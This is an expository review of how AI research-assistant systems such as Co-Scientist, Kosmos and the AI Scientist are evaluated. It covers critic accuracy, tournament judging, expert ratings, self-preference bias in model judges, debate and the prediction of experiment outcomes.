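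The right-hand column matters more for a critic that discards hypotheses before the tournament. To keep nine of the ten correct ones, it would have to let through 71 of the 90 wrong ones, so it would filter out very little. A stricter setting would make it discard many correct hypotheses. A critic this weak is safer for commenting on hypotheses than for discarding them. For that reason, it may be better to send every hypothesis on to the tournament whatever its reviews, as Co-Scientist's pseudocode does.

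An AUC of 0.65 also corresponds to a judge that picks the correct hypothesis in 65% of matches against a wrong one. In the earlier example of a knockout tournament with 16 hypotheses, such a judge found the correct one only 18% of the time. Co-Scientist's judge may do better, because it reads both hypotheses and their reviews side by side, while the AUC comes from scores the critic gave each hypothesis separately. But the reviews are the judge's main evidence, so it would have to make up for their weakness with its own knowledge.

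### Feedback from the meta-review

The Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the critic's prompt. When Gottweis and colleagues tested this guidance with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the AUC from 0.521 to 0.597 on material from recent papers and from 0.629 to 0.634 on GPQA.

The most worrying result in these tests is the critic's starting score of 0.521 on recent papers, which means that without guidance it was barely better than a coin flip. A model is less likely to have seen recent papers in training, so they are probably closer than GPQA to the unfamiliar hypotheses that Co-Scientist has to assess. Some of the critic's success on GPQA may therefore come from recognising established science, which does not help it judge a new claim. The two test sets also differ in other ways, so recency may not be the whole explanation.

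The guidance did help on recent papers, raising the AUC from 0.521 to 0.597. In the example with 100 hypotheses, that gain would increase the number of correct ones in the top 20 from about 2.2 to 3.0. This supports the idea that a critic can do better when it is given guidance on what tends to go wrong, even if another copy of the model wrote that guidance.

The AUC difference of 0.005 on GPQA is too small to matter. With a sample of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, an AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.04, eight times the difference. Scoring the same answers with and without guidance would reduce the noise, but ranking five more pairs in 1,000 correctly would be a negligible gain even if it were real. Guidance may have made little difference because GPQA questions have little in common. A warning that proposals keep confusing cause and consequence could improve the next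 review of a disease mechanism, but it won't help with a problem in quantum mechanics.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newer model, started from an AUC of 0.629 on GPQA without guidance, slightly below the 0.643 that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored without search. The set-ups differed, so this is not a proper comparison of the two models. But a stronger model is not necessarily better at judging its own work, because the wrong answers that remain as a model improves tend to be ones it rates highly.

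### Do revised hypotheses deserve to win?

The test of the Evolution agent comes closest to showing whether revision makes an answer more correct or only more attractive to the judge. An evolved idea ranked first on 134 of the 150 GPQA questions (89%). The share of correct answers was 70.9% without evolution and 75.4% with it, a gain of 4.5 percentage points (interval −2 to 11).

Because this interval includes zero, the data are compatible with a small loss, no gain, or a gain of ten points, which would be very useful. The estimate is positive, and a larger test might confirm a benefit.

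The percentages match 95 and 101 correct answers out of 134, so the comparison seems to cover the questions on which an evolved idea ranked first. If so, the whole gain is six questions. The width of the interval is consistent with evolution correcting about 13 wrong answers and turning about seven right answers wrong.

If so, evolution left the correctness of the answer unchanged on roughly 114 of the 134 questions, yet the evolved version ranked first on all of them. The evolved version therefore ranked first far more often than evolution corrected the answer. This measured result parallels the constructed example in which the writing improved but the science stayed the same.

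The judge may still have been right. On most of those questions both versions were probably correct, and it is reasonable to prefer a correct answer with a clearer explanation. Evolved ideas may also have outnumbered the originals, and if so, they would often have ranked first by chance. But the result weakens the argument that rising ratings show rising quality. On open goals, where nobody can count the correct answers, the 114 cases would look the same as the 13, because in both a newer version moves up the ranking.

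GPQA may understate the benefit of evolution, because a multiple-choice answer leaves little to develop. Revising a research proposal can make an experiment cheaper or add a missing control, and a count of correct answers would capture neither improvement. GPQA could equally hide harm, because revision can make a research hypothesis vaguer and so harder to prove wrong, for instance by merging it with its rival, which can't happen to a multiple-choice answer.

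### The debate prompt

Co-Scientist uses a simulated debate for matches between its top-ranked hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues compared the debate prompt with the simple comparison prompt on accuracy and position bias.

Both measures are necessary because average accuracy can mask position bias. A judge that is right in 65% of matches overall might be right 65% of the time in either order, or it might be right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it comes second. Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals the difference.

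With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the debate prompt did no better than the simple one in general matches. This agrees with what Choi, Zhu and Li found for debates between separate copies of a model. It also supports Co-Scientist's practice of using the simple prompt for most matches, since a debate can take several times as much text as a single comparison. If debate is no more accurate, it would be better to use the extra computation to ask for the verdict twice, with the order of the hypotheses reversed the second time.

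The case for debate therefore depends on how well it compares the strongest hypotheses, where the differences are smallest and a wrong verdict does the most harm. GPQA only partly tests this, because when two answers choose different options, at least one of them contains an error that a simulated expert could find. Two good hypotheses about ALS may contain no such error, so the panel can debate for five turns without finding a reason to prefer either.

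All of these ablations score the system against existing answers or published work. Google has since added a double-blind study, with 30 experts and 450 reviews, of the modules meant to make Co-Scientist more reliable (Schmidgall and colleagues, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, August 2026).

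## Expert ratings of the ideas and papers

Expert opinion is the closest thing to a known answer for an open research goal. A specialist who doesn't know which system wrote a hypothesis is much less prone to self-agreement than Gemini is, but can still judge only how plausible the hypothesis is.

### Do specialists prefer Co-Scientist's hypotheses?

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes how Google's developers collected blind ratings on 11 of the 15 biomedical goals on which Co-Scientist had beaten other models by Elo rating. The experts who had set the goals ranked four answers, with 1 as the best, from Co-Scientist, two ordinary Gemini 2.0 models and OpenAI's o1. They also rated each answer for novelty and impact from 1 to 5.

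Co-Scientist came first, with a mean rank of 2.36 over 11 goals, a novelty rating of 3.64 and an impact rating of 3.09. If the experts had ranked the answers at random, every system would average about 2.5, and Co-Scientist would get 2.36 or better about four times in ten. If one expert had placed Co-Scientist two places lower on one goal, its mean rank would have been 2.55.

The paper calls this evaluation small-scale and says reliable conclusions require further studies. It also says the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings. They may agree on the order, but Co-Scientist's lead is much larger in the Elo ratings than in the experts' ratings, where it is barely ahead. Eleven goals are too few to show whether Gemini's judgments overstated the lead or the experts' ratings understated it.

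The experts knew the problems well because they had chosen them. They had also written their own best guesses, so each had a favourite explanation before reading the answers. An expert might have rated an answer close to that favourite as more important, or as less novel. The form had no rating for correctness. All four answers came from AI systems, so the study did not test whether specialists would prefer Co-Scientist's hypothesis to a colleague's. The experts also did not compare high-ranked and low-ranked hypotheses from the same run, which would have tested the tournament itself.

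The same paper reports a larger review of 78 proposals to use existing drugs against cancer. Co-Scientist wrote each as a Specific Aims page, the summary that scientists submit with a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health. Nine cancer and blood specialists from one institution formed two groups, and each group rated all 78 proposals on 15 questions about importance, rigour and feasibility. Both groups gave consistently high ratings.

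However, before the specialists saw the proposals, an oncologist had removed those that seemed clinically implausible, too toxic or poorly supported. The paper acknowledges that this may partly explain the high ratings. One rejected drug was pamidronate, which some studies link to better outcomes in patients whose cancer has spread to their bones. The oncologist concluded that the drug mainly prevents fractures and other bone complications and does not act on the cancer. This rival explanation of the same patient data came from a person, after Co-Scientist had proposed the drug.

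The two groups' ratings had a Spearman's rho of 0.745, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. This agreement is strong, particularly since removing the weakest proposals usually makes the rest harder to rank. It would mean less if the calculation pooled all 15 questions, because some, such as whether patients need better treatments, have much the same answer for every cancer. Colleagues at one hospital may also share opinions and ways of treating patients, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

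One of the published proposals suggests treating acute myeloid leukaemia with givosiran, a drug for a rare liver disease. Givosiran reduces the production of heme, an iron-containing molecule that some leukaemia cells seem to need in large amounts. The second of the proposal's three aims predicts that the drug will "modulate" oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage in cells, so either an increase or a decrease would satisfy the prediction. The proposal mentions that the drug's target is in the liver, but only as a safety concern, and does not consider whether enough of the drug would reach leukaemia cells in the bone marrow. A specialist could reasonably agree that the disease needs new treatments and that the idea is innovative without having resolved the vague prediction or the question of whether the drug would reach the cells.

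### Does a model's tournament choose the ideas that experts like?

Testing a tournament's choices requires a second method of choosing from the same pool of ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) includes such a test within a large comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human researchers. All the ideas were about prompting, or how to instruct language models. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal, and Claude wrote proposals on the same topics. Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source of any proposal.

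To hide whether a proposal came from a human or a machine, the team used the same template for all of them and had a model rewrite them in one style. In a small test, experts then identified the source correctly only half the time, no better than guessing. Length may still have been a clue, because Claude's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the researchers' averaged 902.

Claude generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic. The program removed duplicates and then ran a *Swiss-style tournament*, which pairs proposals with similar scores in each round and gives the winner of each pair a point. Claude judged five rounds. The top proposals formed one group of 49. Si went through Claude's proposals himself and picked the 49 he thought best as another group. The table gives the reviewers' average scores out of 10.

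| Source of ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Expected effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4.86 | 4.56 | 6.53 | 5.10 | 4.69 |
| Claude, chosen by the tournament | 5.62 | 5.18 | 6.30 | 5.48 | 4.83 |
| Claude, chosen by Si | 5.78 | 5.45 | 6.41 | 5.57 | 5.32 |

For the ideas the tournament chose, only the advantage in novelty held up in all three of the team's statistical tests. The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Still, reviewers with no reason to favour Claude rated its ideas as more novel than those of working researchers, which a model judge from the same family could not have established.

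Only 17 of the 49 ideas Si chose were also among the tournament's 49, and Si's set scored about half a point higher overall. If the shared ideas had the same scores in both sets, Si's other 32 must have averaged about 0.75 points more than the 32 they replaced. By a rough calculation, chance could produce a gap this large, but the result suggests that the tournament left out ideas reviewers would have liked better, and that a single informed reader could find them. Si was well placed to predict the reviewers' taste, because he had helped to design the review form and belongs to the same research community.

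Before the tournament, Si and colleagues tested its judge, Claude, on proposals made from 1,200 conference submissions about language models, pairing accepted papers with rejected ones. Claude identified the accepted paper 71.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-4o. On the new ideas, Claude was only 53.3% accurate at separating the quarter that reviewers rated highest from the quarter they rated lowest. The reviewer from the first AI Scientist was 43.3% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. These percentages fit a test of 60 ideas, in which Claude would have been right on 32, two more than expected from guessing.

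The reviewers did not agree with each other much either. When the team split them into two halves and made the same comparison, the halves matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for human reviewers of the conference submissions. People and Claude both found finished research easier to judge than untested ideas, perhaps because a proposal based on a finished paper describes an idea that has already worked. Because the reviewers agreed so little on the new ideas, Claude's low score does not prove that its judgement was poor, but it does show that a good result on published papers is weak evidence that a judge can rank new hypotheses.

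Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Models may have different priorities. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A model that copied the experts more closely might therefore not get better at finding ideas that work.

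The duplicates matter more to whether these systems produce rival hypotheses. Of every 4,000 ideas Claude generated on a topic, only about 200 (5%) were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for no repeats. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, until the number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing. A system can therefore generate thousands of hypotheses and still give its judge few real alternatives. The count is approximate because it depends on a program that measures text similarity. Co-Scientist also has more ways of generating hypotheses than Claude had in this experiment.

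*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* also examines diversity, comparing the range of model-generated ideas with the range in papers by people. Expert ratings of single ideas cannot measure diversity, because each of ten proposals might impress a reviewer who saw only that one, even if all ten rested on the same assumption.

### How ratings change once somebody does the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the 2024 study, 24 from Claude and 19 from humans. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 new reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

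| Score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Claude's ideas before | Claude's ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Claude's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas lost noticeably only on the overall score. The difference between these losses is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts as one data point, so the experiment shows that Claude's lead disappeared but not that the human ideas were better.

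Chance may have exaggerated the drop. In the full 2024 study, Claude's ideas led the human ones by about 0.4 points on expected effectiveness, but the 24 Claude ideas that researchers carried out had led by 1.2. Ideas that score unusually high in one round of review tend to score lower in the next, whoever wrote them. This probably explains part of the drop in effectiveness, but hardly all of it, since Claude's ideas ended up about 0.7 points behind.

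Cuts to the original plans explain little of the change. Six of Claude's proposals called for human evaluation, often by experts or native speakers, which Si and colleagues replaced with automatic scoring to save money. One reviewer had liked one of these proposals largely because it used native speakers. But the gap remained when the researchers excluded all six.

They found a more important reason in the reviews. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see whether it worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high costs and poor choices of measurement. For example, Claude proposed an elaborate method for making a model's replies more empathetic, but a reviewer noted that it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The basic prompt was a strong rival in practice, and the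 elaborate method had looked better in the written proposal than it was.

Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement about Claude's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. Any system that ranks ideas before testing them may therefore rank them poorly. The same risk applies to a system whose judge imitates specialists' preferences, as Robin's drug judge does, because even perfect imitation would reproduce the specialists' mistakes about untested ideas.

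The findings are limited because all the ideas concerned prompting, where a clever-sounding method is easy to describe but often fails to beat a simple one. The study also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The final scores are still opinions, though the people who gave them had seen results.

Sakana's test of its second AI Scientist shows that reviewers of a finished paper can be misled too. In 2025 the company submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of Sakana's papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

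Lu and colleagues report that the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If decisions were independent, three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. One acceptance out of three therefore shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that its papers are as good as the average submission. Sakana's researchers judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

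People also did much of the selecting. According to *The AI Scientist-v2*, the system proposed about 40 ideas in two batches, and the team picked three that suited the workshop and seemed interesting. The team then ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the most coherent and scientifically sound of the resulting papers. Lu and colleagues describe the criteria as relevance to the workshop, working code and correct formatting. The team did not edit the papers, and wanted to know whether the system could produce one that passed review, not how often it would. But we can't tell from the reviews whether the system could have found its own best paper.

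The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop devoted to ideas that failed. The AI Scientist added a penalty during training to improve how a small neural network handled new combinations of familiar parts, but found no real benefit. The reviewers liked the clear account of the failure and asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should have helped.

Sakana's team checked the code and found a more serious problem. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set, so the experiment partly tested memory. A rival explanation for the penalty's failure is therefore that the experiment was not a good test of whether the penalty helps with new combinations. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap. The team also warned that the paper could mislead readers into thinking that the penalty applied to the network's running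 memory, when it applied to the representation of the input. One of the two reviewers made this mistake and gave the paper a 7.

### Which statements survive an expert check

Experts can avoid some of these difficulties by checking claims one at a time instead of rating a whole idea. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, which analyses datasets and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. Experts tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or support it from published work. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or citations, so they could not simply approve its reasoning.

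The experts found 79.4% of the statements accurate overall. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements about data and confirm 82.1% of those about the literature. Of the *synthesis* statements, which interpret data and literature together, they found only 57.9% accurate. These percentages match 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. Because there were only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

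Synthesis statements are the closest of the three to research hypotheses, because they interpret the findings. A report can therefore be right about most of its facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A critic that checks assumptions separately, as Co-Scientist's does in deep verification, might pass every assumption and miss that the explanation built on them is wrong. The experts could also rate statements only as supported or refuted, so an expert who found published support for an interpretation would mark it as supported, even if another interpretation fitted the data equally well.

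One Kosmos run shows how hard it can be to rule out a rival explanation. The system was studying chemical changes in the brains of cooled mice and found higher levels of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It proposed that the cells were recycling old nucleotides. It then considered a real rival, that the cells were making new ones from scratch, but rejected it because nucleotide levels did not rise and fall with the levels of the raw materials. Mitchener and colleagues consider this step a sign of initiative, but not conclusive, because the data showed only the amount of each chemical at one moment. Choosing between the two explanations would require measuring the rate of each process.

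## Controlled experiments on model critics, judges and debates

Controlled experiments mostly use simpler material than research hypotheses, such as answers to medical questions or short descriptions of machine-learning methods. This lets researchers change one thing at a time, for example which model acts as the judge, or compare a verdict with an already measured result.

### Do judges favour their own work?

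In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to prefer them. This preference alone does not prove bias, because a model that writes the best summaries should prefer its own. Researchers have since tried several ways to isolate self-preference, the part of the preference that quality does not explain.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) added three other models as outside judges. These models voted on each pair of answers, and the team compared their verdicts with those of the judge that had written one of the answers. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The outside judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so the gap between Qwen's and Llama's verdicts is not evidence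 of self-preference by Qwen, which if anything underrated its own answers.

Small models were much more biased. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, overrated its own answers by 41.7 percentage points, while the 14-billion-parameter version did so by only 2.1. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could also be biased, and one overrated its own answers by 4.8 points.

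*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models were often no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more so. Two benchmark judges scored answers from 20 models, and the team kept only pairs whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. They measured how often each model chose its own answer from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline from pairs that did not include that model's answers. This result may not conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who saw the largest improvement between very small and medium-sized models. Making a model more capable does not seem to reduce its bias once it can judge competently.

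Models from 2026 still show the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order and without names. The table compares the average place each model gave its own answers with the average place the other seven gave them. These averages are calculated from the win rates and differences that the team reports.

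| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the other judges gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. This measure can understate the bias of a model that writes good answers. Claude Opus 5, for example, looks only moderately biased, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, which left it little room to rank them higher.

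Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce the bias. When the team labelled every answer with its author, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Judges must be responding to something in the text, which may be the content rather than the style. A model that rates a certain drug as the right treatment will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging. That judge might also be right and the other seven wrong. The experiment cannot yet show whether it is, because the physicians checking the answers have not finished.

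Judges also favour text by related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) on 194 prompts, and no model judged its own text. It compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, and found that judges gave their own family an average of 6.7 points more support than other judges did. In a match that would otherwise be even, that average advantage is worth about 47 Elo points. Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

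Familiarity may explain much of this. The judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) in text from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that judges choose a text because it is predictable. The result fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that style matters. When another model rewrote all the answers in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

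For these four judges, the order of the answers was a bigger problem than the author's model family. Swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs, more often than if the judges had chosen at random. The models are fairly old, but the result shows why Google tested Co-Scientist's debate prompt for position bias.

Some model judges underrate their own answers. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten models judged an Elo tournament of their own answers. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. These percentages depend on the arbitrary starting value of the Elo ratings, so the direction of the differences is more informative than their size.

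One recent experiment found no self-preference. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Five models, including those three, then predicted the score after each change. On average, a model was no more optimistic about its own ideas than the other models were. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations of the actual score changes, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.08.

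Judges may therefore be fairer when they predict a measurable result than when they choose the text they like better. But the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. A model that is overconfident in its own ideas might exaggerate both the gains and the losses, and these errors would cancel out in the average.

### When one model wrote both hypotheses

Chen and colleagues use a model of judging that resembles the one behind Elo ratings. The chance that a judge prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B rises with this sum:

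(quality of A − quality of B) + (bias towards A − bias towards B)

If the judge wrote both hypotheses and favours both equally, the second bracket is zero, so self-preference cannot decide a match between two of Gemini's hypotheses. Most matches in a Co-Scientist tournament are of this kind. The bias does not cancel when a critic gives one hypothesis an absolute score, so the reviews may still be too generous to all the hypotheses.

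A judge may also be biased between two hypotheses that it wrote itself. If it favours text that it finds predictable, it will favour the more conventional hypothesis, which would put a rival to the usual explanation at a disadvantage. This is an inference, because the experiments compared answers by different models, not two answers by the same model. But it is a more plausible danger for Co-Scientist than a simple preference for its own work.

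Authorship matters when a scientist adds a hypothesis to a tournament of Gemini's hypotheses. If the scientist's hypothesis is as good as Gemini's, and Gemini's text has the average family advantage that Awuni and colleagues measured, the scientist's hypothesis would win about 43% of its matches instead of 50%. Its chance of surviving four knockout rounds would drop from 6.3% to 3.5%. The experts' best guesses in Google's test with 15 research goals may have had this kind of handicap. Having a model rewrite every hypothesis in the same style should reduce the handicap, but it could also change their scientific content.

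Robin avoids most of this problem because Claude judges ideas that o4-mini wrote. The problem would return if a scientist added a drug candidate suggested by Claude to Robin's list.

### Finding errors without new information

A critic that has only the hypothesis and its own training must find mistakes by reasoning through the hypothesis again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to correct their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback. Accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell, because the models also changed correct answers. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which is impossible for an open research question.

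Some current models predict more accurately when they reason for longer, even with no new information. Bansal and colleagues varied how much reasoning models did before predicting a score. They measured accuracy with R², the share of variation that the predictions and the actual results have in common, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 hardly improved. However, reasoning before an answer is not quite the same as reviewing a finished one, which may already have committed the model to a mistake.

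Outcomes in the natural sciences are harder to predict. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) collected 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. They chose experiments published after March 2025 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the results in training. Each question required a multiple-choice answer, a number or an explanation. The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20% correctly.

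The experts, however, could judge when their predictions were reliable. Their accuracy was about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of how they rated an outcome's predictability or their own confidence. A model's guess can still be useful, but its confidence rating doesn't help a scientist decide which guesses to follow up.

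Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background knowledge. Notes that experts had collected from earlier studies raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Notes that the models wrote themselves often lowered accuracy by introducing misleading assumptions or irrelevant details. Combining the two was usually worse than giving the experts' notes alone.

Co-Scientist's simulation review depends on the ability that *SciPredict* measures, and Gemini supplies its own background knowledge for the review. A simulated failure may still be worth checking, but a simulation that runs smoothly is weak evidence that the real experiment would.

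A shallow literature search can make a model's predictions less accurate. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models which of two methods from published AI papers had performed better. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the better method both times. On 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without a search. When it could read the abstracts of related papers, its score fell to 38.8%, apparently because the abstracts made it favour older ideas. Its score rose to 53.0% when it had summaries of the whole papers, written to answer its specific query. Access to a search engine therefore does not guarantee that a critic will judge better, and developers should report what the critic reads.

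### Debate and shared errors

Debate works best when the debaters know something that the judge does not. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. After a debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without one. The debaters could quote from the text, so the judge received evidence as well as arguments.

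Copies of one model that have read the same material cannot inform each other in this way. In experiments by Choi, Zhu and Li, a simple vote usually did about as well as, or better than, a debate between copies. Huang and colleagues had also found that voting beat debate on school mathematics when both used the same number of model answers.

Agents can also persuade each other to abandon the right answer, which may be why accuracy on formal logic fell during the debates that Choi and colleagues ran. In a vote among separate answers, agents can't give in to a mistaken majority. Co-Scientist's simulated experts may be even more likely to agree with each other, since one model writes everything they say.

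Assigning somebody to dissent is one possible remedy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, one of the two debaters always had to defend the wrong answer. Co-Scientist's pseudocode, though not its published prompt, also gives each hypothesis an advocate. But if both advocates are Gemini and read the same reviews, they can use only facts that Gemini knows or the reviews contain. Khan and colleagues' experiment suggests letting each advocate search the literature for its own side and quote what it finds to the judge.

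Another remedy is to use models from several companies, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Developers who replace a weak judge with a strong one may therefore get better verdicts, but from a judge whose remaining mistakes match those of the model it is judging.

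Mixed panels have produced modest gains. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six OpenAI and Anthropic models rank each other's answers and their own. They compared the rankings for each question with a ranking of the models based on human votes.

| Who ranked the answers | Average correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Weakest single judge | 0.024 |
| Best single judge | 0.313 |
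| All six, taking the average place | 0.300 |
| All six, best way of combining the rankings | 0.367 |

Averaging the six rankings was slightly worse than using the best judge alone. The method in the last row, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the individual judges on as few pairs as possible, did better. But the team compared several methods, and the best of several will look good partly by luck. The correlations are also low partly because the human ranking describes the models in general, while a weaker model sometimes writes the best answer to a particular question, so even an accurate judge would sometimes disagree with that ranking.

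Zhang and colleagues tried to correct each judge's bias instead. A small neural network compares the two candidate answers with the answer the judge would have given. If one candidate closely resembles the judge's answer, the network can reduce how much the verdict changes the Elo ratings. The team trained the network without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges. On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

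This is a large improvement, and a tournament like Co-Scientist's could adopt the method if it used several judges. The method's main weakness, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that training judges to agree will reinforce any bias most of them share. A panel can correct GLM-4-Flash's high rating of itself because the other nine judges do not rate it as highly.

The choice of judging panel can also change the winner. Awuni and colleagues compared panels of different composition with one that gave every model family equal weight, and the outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. A laboratory that can run only five experiments might therefore test different hypotheses depending on which model families judged them. Running the tournament twice with different judges would show which of the top hypotheses depend on the choice of judges.

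### Predicting which idea will work

Model judges of research ideas are usually evaluated against experts' opinions. *Ideation Arena* (2026) compares 14 model judges with experts who chose between research proposals. The judges agreed with the experts on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, and least often on feasibility. However, matching the experts is a doubtful goal, because experts' ratings of untested ideas poorly predicted their ratings once the work was done.

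Wen and colleagues therefore used experimental results as the standard. Their test contained 1,585 pairs of methods, and at least one method in each pair was too recent for GPT-4.1 to have seen in training. With a literature search but no special training, GPT-4.1 scored just over 51%. After the team trained it on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, it scored 77%.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but the score expected from guessing depends on how the guesses are made. A model had to be right in both orders, so one that chose at random each time would score 25%. One that always chose the longer description would give the same answer in both orders and might score about 50% without any real ability. GPT-4.1's 51% could therefore mean either that it has some ability but is sensitive to order, or that it is consistent but has very little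 ability.

The team also compared its trained system with 25 language-technology researchers on 45 difficult pairs. The system was right on 29 pairs. The researchers, voting in groups of five, were right on 22, about the same as guessing. Picking the best researcher for each topic after seeing the results raised the human score to 27. The system's seven-pair lead could be luck, but the researchers' score is a reason to be cautious about treating expert opinion as the correct answer. Unlike the system, the researchers also did badly on pairs where the less effective method had the more complicated mathematics.

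A harder test used ideas from the study in which researchers carried out proposals from Claude and from people. These ideas were unpublished, so the system could not have been trained on them. It correctly predicted whether the idea would beat the existing method in 21 of 33 cases. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out chance, and if most of the new ideas failed, always predicting that the existing method was better would also have scored well.

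In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on results from public leaderboards. They used the same strict scoring, so coin flips would score 25%. The table shows how well the models did on language tasks, the field the training data came from, and on other fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

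| Model | Language tasks | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
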